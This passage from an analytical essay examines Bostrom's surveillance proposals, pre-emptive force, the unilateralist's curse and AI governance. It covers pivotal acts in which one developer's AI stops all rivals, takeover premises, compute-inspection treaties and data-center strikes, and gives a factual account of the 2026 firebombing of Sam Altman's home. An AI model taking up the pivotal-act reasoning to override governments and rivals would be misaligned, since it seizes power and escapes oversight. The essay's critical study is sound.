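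The conclusion is narrower than it looks, because Bostrom was looking for a *general* ability to survive whatever comes out of the urn. A remedy fails his test if it deals with only some black balls. A government worried about one danger, such as engineered smallpox, has no reason to use that test. For biotechnology, Bostrom recommends targeted controls, including licenses, background checks for laboratory staff, and a small number of closely monitored companies that make DNA to order.

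### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive policing could involve. A panopticon is a prison in which an unseen guard can watch every inmate. In Bostrom's version, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that face in all directions. The tag sends encrypted video and sound to AI software, which alerts a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" if it detects suspicious activity. The officer can question the wearer through the tag or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them, while other software and other officials monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the ways a government could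 use such a system.

Bostrom suggests that if the cost of monitoring one person fell to around $140 a year, the whole world could have the system for less than 1 percent of world GDP. Inverse, an online magazine, reported this as $140 per tag, which makes it sound like a single purchase. Bostrom's claim holds only if world GDP per person exceeds $14,000. In 2019 the figure was a little over $11,000 at market exchange rates, so the system would have cost about 1.2 percent of world GDP. At purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries, it was more than $17,000, so the system would have cost about 0.8 percent. The claim was true only on this second measure, which suits the wages of local officers better than the price of cameras and chips, since those cost much the same everywhere.

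Either way, Bostrom was roughly right that money would not be the main obstacle. AI has since made large-scale surveillance cheaper still. *From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 paper on AI and authoritarian government, describes a dramatic reduction in the cost and labor it requires. But the cost depends heavily on how often the software is wrong. If it falsely flagged each wearer once a month, and an officer needed ten minutes to clear each alarm, the stations would need about 5.5 million officers working eight-hour shifts every day.

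Bostrom adds that the system would plausibly pay for itself by preventing ordinary crime. He doesn't estimate the savings, and they would be hard to estimate because a government that could see every offense would also have to decide which ones to punish.

### One in a million, and a hundred for one

Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. One in a million would be about 8,000 people. If they all had an easily made weapon, each would have to kill an average of 150,000 others to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. An average of 150,000 is close to the higher estimates of the Hiroshima bomb's death toll by the end of 1945. This calculation assumes that all 8,000 act and succeed, and that people keep living in cities as the attacks go on, so it probably overstates the toll. But even a tenth of it, 120 million deaths, would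 exceed the death toll of the Second World War.

With the same numbers, 80 cities would still burn if the police stopped 99 percent of the attackers. If the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions after a single release, they would have to stop all 8,000. Bostrom concludes that in such a case no state could stay outside the system, not even one whose constitution protects privacy. He compares a country that stayed out to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. Here his argument comes closest to the emergency politics that worries the critics, because a constitutional right becomes a reason for other governments to intervene.

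He also considers a government without universal monitoring, which might jail anyone judged, on "unreliable indicators," to have more than a 1 percent chance of attempting to destroy a city. He predicts that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter, but he does not say that the policy would be right.

The forecast assumes a surprisingly accurate test. To catch all 8,000 plotters while jailing only 800,000 innocent people, the police could wrongly suspect no more than one innocent person in ten thousand. With a test that wrongly flagged one in a hundred, which would be very good for guessing at intentions, they would jail 80 million innocent people. That is ten thousand for each plotter, and several times the number of people now in prison worldwide. The police could still reach the hundred-to-one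 ratio with much better evidence, such as purchases of rare materials, but in the easy-nukes scenario the materials are everywhere.

### Does Bostrom recommend the surveillance?

Bostrom repeatedly qualifies his argument. He writes that he says almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance and global governance because they are already well known, and he "offers no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against. He concludes that the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason to strengthen surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that other reasons may outweigh. He considers the strength of this reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

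Bostrom took the same position in public. In April 2019 the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell reported that he had argued in favor of mass surveillance at TED, but it also quoted him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". In the TED interview he stressed that surveillance and global governance both carry "massive risks".

Yet Bostrom published the paper in *Global Policy*, a journal for policymakers as well as scholars, with a box headed "Policy Implications". It says that for a general ability to protect itself against weapons like easy nukes, civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", in some scenarios before anyone invented the weapon. The box includes the targeted alternatives for biotechnology but no warning about tyranny. In his TED talk, Bostrom said of policing and global governance that "we probably would need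 both", and joked that calling the surveillance device a freedom tag would make it "go down better".

Bostrom and van der Merwe retold the argument for general readers in *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021). They again declined to judge the balance and advised leaders to begin with partial solutions. But they closed by telling readers with influence over policing or global governance that fundamental changes there "might be the only way to stabilise our civilisation".

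Scholars have sometimes read Bostrom as making a stronger claim than his disclaimers support. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, summarize him as holding that unknown technological threats provide a strong reason for a world government and unprecedented surveillance. Bostrom called it a considerable reason but said its strength depends on the probability that the hypothesis is true, which he left open.

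Bostrom recommends giving surveillance more weight than people usually give it, but his defenders are right that he does not recommend building the Panopticon. His critics are right that he gives much less space to the case against it. His general discussion of the harms is one paragraph of six sentences, although he returns to the danger of oppression when he discusses timing. He also remarks that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, one superpower could become strong enough to impose a solution on everyone else, and that the means need not all be "fully legitimate". A reader looking for permission to take extraordinary measures could find it in those remarks. In the terms of securitization theory, the paper is at most a securitizing move, and no government has accepted it as grounds for a universal monitoring system.

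### Building the system before the danger appears

Most people who accept the hypothesis would still prefer to wait until someone discovers an actual black ball. Bostrom answers that waiting may not work. A laboratory could publish a result, and a week later a blogger could explain how anyone might use it to kill millions. A reliable surveillance system would take years to build, but governments might have only days to respond. He points out that the superpowers lived with the fear of nuclear war for decades and made only limited progress on disarmament. Nathan and Hyams found some support for this pessimism when they interviewed 16 people who work on the governance of AI and biotechnology. Several thought that governments react only after a disaster, and one United Nations official said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

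Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it creates a risk even if nobody means to turn the key. He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that police may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and anyone who later gained power could abuse them. As a safeguard, Bostrom proposes "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system operates and each official sees only the information needed for a decision. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic.

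His last point is plausible, because a frightened government would probably choose speed over safeguards. But a standby system also removes the delay that gives opponents time to object. The danger is hypothetical and the measure permanent, a combination that Corry's opponents feared the language of risk would produce.

### Objections to the hypothesis and its remedies

One doubt concerns the attackers' motives and abilities. Some would be terrorists with political aims, who may want to bargain rather than end civilization. People who want destruction for its own sake are rarer and may be less able to organize it. Bostrom can cite the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither obtained a weapon that could kill on the scale he describes, so they are better evidence of motive than of ability. In his "easy nukes" scenario, though, ability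 hardly matters, because the weapon is no longer hard to make and many more people could attack.

Defensive technology could also close the gap. Cheap vaccines or good protective masks might defeat an engineered virus even if nobody was watching the person who released it. Some defenders of fast progress conclude that inventors should draw from the urn as quickly as possible, because every black ball may have an antidote and a faster pace shortens the wait for it. But an attacker has to release a virus only once, in one place, while a vaccine must be distributed to billions of people after it is discovered. Bostrom would add that a weapon counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it devastates civilization *despite* the available defenses. That answers the objection by definition, but it leaves open whether any such weapon exists, and so far nobody has shown that one does.

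Other critics accept the danger but object to the remedy. A world authority with total surveillance would need to hold on to power, so it would have reasons to suppress dissent, block inventions that helped its rivals, and develop dangerous weapons itself. Bostrom allows that a global institution might keep nuclear weapons to stop any state from rearming. Some of the deadliest episodes in history, including famines and purges, took place in states with little effective domestic opposition. If such a regime could never be removed, it would itself be an existential catastrophe. Bostrom concedes in a note that either of his remedies might increase the world's total vulnerability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper on the effects of very rapid AI progress, notes that surveillance could help governments catch bioterrorists and people plotting coups, but could also help a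 regime entrench itself for a very long time.

The phrase "effective global governance" has a related problem. Bostrom writes that such governance makes the solution to the safe first strike trivial, because the authority simply forbids everyone to use the weapon. But calling the authority effective assumes that it wants to do the right thing and does not make serious mistakes, which is most of what a skeptic doubts. Governments often have the power to solve a shared problem but make it worse instead, as when they subsidize fossil fuels.

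Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020) that a certain kind of complexity makes societies fragile and can be a source of catastrophic or even existential risk, without anyone intending harm. *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises*, an entry on an effective-altruist forum, states a version that mirrors Bostrom's hypothesis, in which a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain if technological development continues indefinitely. Surveillance would do little about this danger, because no one is plotting it. A worldwide monitoring network could even make societies more fragile, because it would be one more complicated system on which everything depended.

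The astronomer Milan Ćirković offers milder measures, which he presents as additions to Bostrom's list. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he proposes that researchers map the space of possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares this to the work of a mechanic, who can repair a car without knowing every part because he has a good mental picture of how the parts fit together. However, a good map of the dangers would also help people who were looking for them, and Bostrom notes the same hazard in risk assessment generally.

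Ćirković also suggests reducing the apocalyptic residual by opposing totalitarianism, which he thinks can add people to it. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about real terrorists, and by Bostrom's arithmetic even a large reduction in their number would cut the risk only slightly. The idea is more useful as a warning about the Panopticon, since a government that oppressed its citizens to catch the residual might enlarge it.

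### How far the argument reaches

The hypothesis justifies the Panopticon only if the urn contains a weapon of the easy-nukes type, defenses and targeted controls fail against it, the surveillance works almost perfectly, and the gain exceeds the added danger of tyranny. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance this century of a weapon that only total surveillance could stop, and that the system would succeed half the time. Building the system would then have a 1 percent chance of preventing a disaster. If it also raised the chance of an equally bad tyranny by more than 1 percentage point, the world would be safer without it. Nobody has a reliable estimate of either number, and Bostrom does not offer one.

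The targeted measures need much less support. A license to run a high-risk laboratory, or a background check on its staff, is not an extraordinary measure under the working test if a legislature adopts it openly and courts can review it. In the TED interview, Bostrom suggested that laboratories might send their designs to four or five places worldwide that would make the DNA and mail it back. That would require a treaty between states, but a single country could begin by requiring its own suppliers to check who their customers are.

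## May one state, company or person act alone to prevent a catastrophe?

A treaty on a dangerous technology binds only the governments that sign it. In *Existential Risks*, the paper in which he defined the term, Bostrom (2002) argued that other states may have to attack a government that refuses to sign. Companies and individuals can face a similar choice if they believe a catastrophe is coming and nobody in authority will stop it.

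### Bostrom on pre-emptive force

Bostrom imagined a laboratory that has just built an "assembler", a machine that can make almost anything atom by atom. Somebody could use it to make microscopic, self-copying robots that destroy the biosphere, and a defense would be much harder to build than the robots. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, and eventually a hate group or a lone killer will get one. Bostrom thought governments would have to restrict and monitor assemblers everywhere until they had a working defense.

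Bostrom hoped that most states would agree willingly. The coalition would put pressure on any that refused and, if persuasion failed, threaten or use force. He argued that the need to prevent humanity's destruction overrides the usual moral ban on violating another country's sovereignty, and that acting would be "a responsibility that must not be abrogated". The target need not have attacked anybody. He counted even the decision to develop such a technology without sufficient regulation as an act of aggression, because it puts the rest of the world at greater risk than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions would.

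In the earlier example of the power plant and the missile, Bostrom would have governments treat a reckless laboratory like the missile. His comparison of the risks is reasonable, because most missiles fired at random would land in the sea or on thinly populated land, whereas even a 1 percent chance of extinction meant about 60 million expected deaths at the 2002 world population. The legal case is much weaker. The UN Charter lets a state use force only in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization, and building a laboratory is not an armed attack.

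Bostrom attached conditions to pre-emption. Failure to act must carry a high probability of existential catastrophe, persuasion must come first, and the intervention should go no further than reducing the threat to an acceptable level. He suggested that the attackers might compensate the target country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame for their leaders' decisions. He also wanted the public to discuss the scenario in advance, since democracies find it hard to act without some public support. He recommended a gradual shift from unilateral national strength to an integrated international security system, so he saw pre-emption as a fallback for when cooperation fails.

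Even so, this passage is better evidence for the critics than anything in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, where Bostrom declined to judge the overall balance. In this passage he says that a strike is a duty in the extreme case. His conditions also don't specify who decides whether they are met, so in practice the attacker would judge that catastrophe was likely and that talks had failed. Bostrom rules out waiting for a visible demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might itself be the catastrophe. That follows from his premises, but it also means acting before the evidence that would most clearly expose a false alarm is available.

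Governments do make this kind of mistake. A year after the paper appeared, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, telling their publics that it had weapons of mass destruction and that diplomacy had been exhausted. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Iraq was not an existential threat in Bostrom's sense, but the invading governments thought they had met conditions much like his. Proposals to enforce a ban on AI with strikes on data centers face the same problem.

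### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom later helped to develop one of the best arguments against acting alone, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The paper considers situations in which any one of several actors can do something that affects everybody. In one example, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the harms and goes ahead. Even if all twenty want only what is best for the world, the country with the most optimistic estimate decides for all of them, because none needs the others' consent.

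Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. If the bidders' guesses about an object's value are right on average, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high and will pay too much.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose an act would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* actors has a probability *p* of mistakenly thinking it beneficial. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them acts is

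1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

Here 1 − *p* is the chance that a single actor judges correctly, and (1 − *p*) raised to the power *N* is the chance that all *N* actors do. If ten actors each err with a probability of 0.1, the chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the harmful act happens about 65 percent of the time. If the ten followed a majority vote instead, at least six would have to err, and the chance of that is about one in 7,000.

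| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts if each errs 10 percent of the time | Chance that someone acts if each errs 1 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| 5 | 41 percent | 5 percent |
| 10 | 65 percent | 10 percent |
| 20 | 88 percent | 18 percent |
| 50 | 99 percent | 39 percent |

*p* depends on how harmful the act is. In the paper's model, each actor's estimate is the true value plus a random error, so people mistake a mildly harmful act for a good one more often than they mistake a terrible one. If the harm is as large as a typical error (one standard deviation), each actor wrongly judges the act to be good about 16 percent of the time, and with four actors the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent.

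The formula overstates the danger when the actors' mistakes are linked. Ten governments that rely on the same intelligence report will all be right or all be wrong, so the chance of a mistaken act stays close to 10 percent. But then a vote among them would not help either.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat is a possible historical example. In 1939 he realized that splitting uranium might lead to a bomb, and he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that the Germans were already working on one, so he confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that the Americans would use the bomb offensively. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his decision to confide in colleagues was a mistake, but he based it on an estimate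 that he later rejected.

The paper proposes a "principle of conformity", under which actors in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can pool their information, or defer to a law or a vote while continuing to disagree, which the paper calls "comply in action, defy in thought". They can also discount their own estimates, as experienced bidders bid less than they think an object is worth. Under the paper's assumptions, one of two actors should go ahead only if the estimated benefit is larger than about half the typical error in such estimates, and one of four only if it is larger than the whole typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on a forum about rationality and AI, adds that people often mistake the curse for a flaw that affects every kind of agent, when an actor who corrects for it properly largely escapes it.

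*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) accepted the argument but pointed out that institutions often deal with the problem already. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should send it on for testing, because later stages exist to catch the danger. Armstrong thought the curse matters most where no such protection exists, as with rare disasters, poorly regulated industries and new technologies, and he placed future AI in all three groups.

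Armstrong's point helps show how far the curse counts against states. Only a few governments could carry out the strike that Bostrom describes, which keeps *N* small. But each may be quite likely to err, since its leaders would be frightened and would rely on secret intelligence, and no later stage of testing can undo a bombing. Bostrom's passage covers "a powerful nation or a coalition of states," and it matters a great deal which of them attacks. The curse hardly applies if most of the world's governments have examined the evidence independently and agree, but one powerful state that goes ahead while the others object is in the position of the twentieth country with the sulfate particles.

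### Pivotal acts by AI developers

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and has warned for two decades that AI could kill everyone, introduced the term "pivotal act". *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a forum post that objects to loose use of the term, quotes the original definition, which covers actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". In debates about AI, the term usually means a single decisive action by which one developer with an advanced system ends the danger from everybody else's. The case for it rests on several premises:

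1. An AI system far more capable than people will destroy humanity by default, because nobody knows how to make such a system reliably do what its makers want.
2. Once one group can build such a system, others will follow, and careful groups will be slower than reckless ones.
3. Governments will not agree on an effective halt in time.
4. A careful group could build a more limited system that does exactly what it is told, and that is still powerful enough to stop the others.

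Defenders of acting alone say they would prefer a competent worldwide collaboration, but since none exists, the job falls to whoever can do it. The formula for the unilateralist's curse even supports their case. If ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of building a system that kills everyone, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will, so a company that stopped the other nine would seem to do the world a great service.

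The same arithmetic applies to the rescuers. If several companies are ready to stop the rest, the first to act will probably be the one most confident that its own system is safe. That company may be overconfident, which is the danger the second premise attributes to reckless developers. The fourth premise is also doubtful, because it requires one company to solve, at least for a limited system, a problem that is unsolved according to the first premise. Defenders can reply that a system built for one task is easier to control than a general one. That may be true, but the company would have to be right about it on the first attempt, and outsiders could not check.

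In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to planning a pivotal act as well as to carrying one out. He argued that an institution that intends to carry out such an act creates distrust and conflict and worsens the race to build AI. If a company's rivals learn that it means to shut them down, they have a reason to finish first, and governments have a reason to seize the company. This harm occurs even if the company never carries out its plan or is wrong about what its system can do. Critch was glad that the successful AI laboratories did not seem to share this philosophy.

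In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he accepted that humanity may need to change course but argued that many acts by many people and institutions could bring that about. This would take more coordination than a single act, but he thought it more practical and less extreme in its risks. One of his examples was an "AI immune system" for the world. Yudkowsky answered in the comments that such a system would also need measures outside the Overton window, the range of policies the public currently accepts. If Yudkowsky is right, spreading the work among many institutions would still require extraordinary measures, but those institutions could refuse to take part. A legislature can reject its share of a process or repeal it later, whereas nobody outside the company has a say in a pivotal act.

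Their disagreement is largely about time. Critch's process may be too slow to matter if dangerous systems are a year or two away and governments are not moving, but if there are ten years, a plan to override everybody throws away the chance to persuade them. Defenders of pivotal acts object that critics rely on general rules, such as that no single heroic act solves a complex problem, and that following such a rule would be fatal in the one case where it fails. But everyone who wants to break a rule thinks their case is the exception, and by the logic of the unilateralist's curse, some of them will be wrong.

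A pivotal act would be about as extraordinary as a measure can be under the working test. It would bypass every legislature and court, depend on secrecy, and probably involve force. It would also give a private company more power than any elected government has ever held. If the company kept that power permanently and used it badly, that could also be an existential catastrophe.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

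At 3:37 a.m. on April 10, 2026, somebody threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses in San Francisco that belong to Altman. It set fire to the top of a driveway gate but hurt nobody. About an hour and a half later, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. In *Criminal Complaint*, the sworn statement behind the federal charges, FBI agent Villalobos (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama threw the bomb. She also alleges that he was carrying kerosene, had struck the building's glass doors with a chair, and had told guards he came to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

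Villalobos describes a three-part document that police found on the suspect. The first part lists the names and addresses of AI executives and investors, and says that because the writer advocates killing, he must "lead by example". The second, on "our impending extinction", discusses the danger AI poses to humanity. The third is a letter to Altman in case he survived. If the suspect wrote the document, his stated reason was the danger that existential-risk campaigners warn about.

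A stated reason is not a full explanation, however. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports his lawyer's statement that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. He has pleaded not guilty in the state case, which includes charges of attempted murder and attempted arson, and also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm. In July the court heard that his diagnosis qualified him for diversion (treatment in place of prosecution), but his lawyers were not requesting it at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19. Maxwell (2026), in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, reported that investigators suspected he might have had help and were looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel.

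Commentators soon called him a PauseAI activist. According to PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), he had joined its public Discord forum about two years earlier and had posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators found one ambiguous and warned him. He held no role in the group and attended none of its events. After the attack, PauseAI banned him from the forum and Discord banned him from its platform. eWeek's *Sam Altman Attack Suspect Warned AI Could ‘Lead to Human Extinction’* reports that his messages grew more urgent. He used the name "Butlerian Jihadist", after a war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels, and once wrote that it was "time to actually act".

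PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. The president of the Future of Life Institute called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026). Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI, a separate protest group, also condemned it and said he had never been a member.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026) reported that some Silicon Valley figures nonetheless accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence. PauseAI replied that peaceful movements give people who fear for their future a way to act, and that without such movements there would be isolated, desperate people with nobody urging restraint. The case gives only limited support to either side. The suspect had found a peaceful movement and a moderator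 had warned him, yet he allegedly attacked anyway. However, nobody can count the people whom such a movement has talked out of violence.

Even a very peaceful movement cannot get the risk down to zero. Suppose a million people believe that AI will soon kill everyone, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of concluding that killing an executive would help. By the formula, the chance that at least one of them reaches that conclusion is about 63 percent. The curse is therefore a stronger objection to individuals acting alone than to states or companies doing so, because there are so many more individuals. It also gives the movement a practical reason to reject violence absolutely, because if a million people judge each case for themselves, at least one is likely to get it wrong. Even a utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's enormous numbers can endorse an absolute rule on these grounds.

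The killing would also have failed to achieve its aim. OpenAI has thousands of employees, its several competitors would have kept working, and the public would have become more sympathetic to the companies. Society already has strong protections, in Armstrong's sense, against such acts, because murder and arson are crimes everywhere.

Governments can turn an attack like this into a reason for extraordinary measures. *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), from the U.S. Attorney's Office, reports that the district's federal prosecutor promised to treat the case as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that the defendant had meant to change public policy or coerce officials. The charges were ordinary ones in ordinary courts, as they should have been. A broader campaign against groups that warn about AI would be different, because it would give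 emergency powers to the opponents of groups accused of wanting such powers.

### What if the majority is wrong?

People who defer to others can also bring about a catastrophe. The unilateralist's curse works in reverse when every actor has a veto. If ten governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty fails 65 percent of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where any one of the five permanent members can block a resolution. So the curse doesn't justify requiring everyone's consent before acting. Deciding by something closer to a majority reduces the risk of both wrongly acting and wrongly blocking action.

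Some people who acted alone also seem, in hindsight, to have been right. The paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government history of the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents would presumably have voted against releasing them. The paper concedes that following the principle of conformity might not have led to better outcomes in the past, and *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a critical forum post, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded better than the ones who did harm. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that a bias toward acting alone was a useful correction, which may no longer be true of modern science. They also suggest that the imaginary vote in Ellsberg's case might include the public, who might well have wanted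 to know.

Ellsberg also differs from a government that launches a strike or a company that carries out a pivotal act, because he gave other people information and left the decision about the war to them. The difference is not absolute, since publishing the recipe for a deadly virus also only gives people information. But most of what a lone dissenter can do about AI resembles what Ellsberg did. An employee can resign, publish evidence of danger or testify to a legislature, and others can disregard the evidence if the employee turns out to be wrong.

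The hardest case is when the majority is wrong, the danger is close, and persuasion has failed. The unilateralist's curse gives actors a reason to discount their own judgment, though a large enough danger could still justify acting after that discount. But evidence that strong should usually convince some others, so an actor who cannot win over anybody has a reason to doubt it. Governments may also accept the evidence and still refuse to act because of the burden, as some have done over climate change. Anyone who acts alone then has to argue that one party may impose heavy burdens on people who understood the danger and chose not to bear them, rather than that those people have the facts wrong.

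People in a field can sometimes agree on restraint faster than either side of this argument assumes. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed, without any government forcing them, to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the safety concerns. The moratorium held until February 1975, when scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines for resuming the work. But they were a fairly small community, and biotechnology was not yet an industry, so few of them stood to lose much money by waiting.

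## Is an enforced pause on AI an emergency measure?

The biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had little money at stake, but AI companies have a great deal, and one that stops alone falls behind the others. Scribner (2026) reports in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* that OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed development over safety concerns but resumed once they had put new safeguards in place. In July 2026 both companies supported a call for governments to create a coordinated framework for slowing risky jumps in capability.

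In an enforced pause, governments halt some AI development and police compliance. Stopping a product is not extraordinary in itself, since governments routinely ban drugs and pesticides. Under the working test, whether a pause is an emergency measure depends on how governments adopt it and what they do to people who ignore it.

### Five calls for a halt

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and to use the time to write shared safety rules. Thousands of people signed it. The pause had to be "public and verifiable", and if the labs did not agree to one quickly, the signatories wanted governments to "institute a moratorium". No major lab stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium.

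Yudkowsky called for much more in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article in TIME magazine. He wanted governments to agree to shut down all the large clusters of chips that train AI, limit the computing power that anyone, including an army, could use for training, lower that limit as methods improved, and track every such chip sold. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster anyway, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

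The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing AI that would significantly outperform humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would be lifted only once there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely and keep control, and "strong public buy-in". The text appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and tens of thousands of people signed it. In the sponsors' own polling, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 percent of people agreed and 5 percent supported the status quo.

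The Statement requires public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it. Similarly, a company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Placing the burden this way seems fair when the possible harm is extinction and would fall on people who never agreed to the risk. But the Statement does not define "broad" or "strong", so a government that liked the ban could keep saying that the conditions for lifting it had not been met.

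In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Andrea Miotti, head of the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments to act without "waiting for another warning shot", meaning an incident that reveals a danger without causing a catastrophe. ControlAI's website *Superintelligent AI* also presents prohibition as the way to prevent an extinction risk on a par with nuclear war.

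The remaining proposal, by far the most detailed, is a complete treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They admit that governments do not yet have the will to sign it.

### How the draft agreement would work

Scher and colleagues make a securitizing move, with humanity as its referent object, when they call superintelligence "an existential threat that demands preemptive action". The agreement they propose would begin with the United States and China, which would form an Executive Council and could admit others to it. A technical body would coordinate inspections. The agreement's main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The unit for computers is the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia.

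| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and only with approved techniques |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
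| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Allowed only in declared and monitored facilities |
| Running existing models | Allowed, with checks that the chips are not training new ones |

The ban would start at a lower level of computation than companies had already used to train models by 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They allow exceptions for activities such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

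The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at realistic speeds, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore do some training without the required approval, but could hardly carry out a banned run.

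Governments would have 120 days to find every larger cluster, move it into a declared facility and register it. They would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors could watch the facilities in person or through tamper-proof cameras, measure their power use, and rerun some of the work to check what the owners had declared. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch the chips off. If the council suspected a hidden site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year.

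The agreement also restricts research, because better algorithms could achieve the same results with less computing power. The restrictions cover work that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and monitor the rest. The ban extends to funding, teaching and publishing prohibited research. Governments would punish violations, interview researchers, and track where people who once worked in the field are employed.

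The agreement would have no end date. The council would hold a review conference every three years. Under the proposal, the restrictions would be lifted once researchers have solved alignment problems reliably for years and agree on which methods work. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The proposal also calls for strong controls on misuse and a globally monitored project to continue development. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its machines for making advanced chips.

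### Strikes on data centers

Enforcement would normally begin with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, Scher and colleagues would allow "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that any state or group is working toward superintelligence could sabotage the work through cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. It would have to act proportionately and publish its target and the conditions under which it would stop. It could not use the action to annex territory or overthrow a government. These limits are much more specific than those in Bostrom's 2002 passage on pre-emption.

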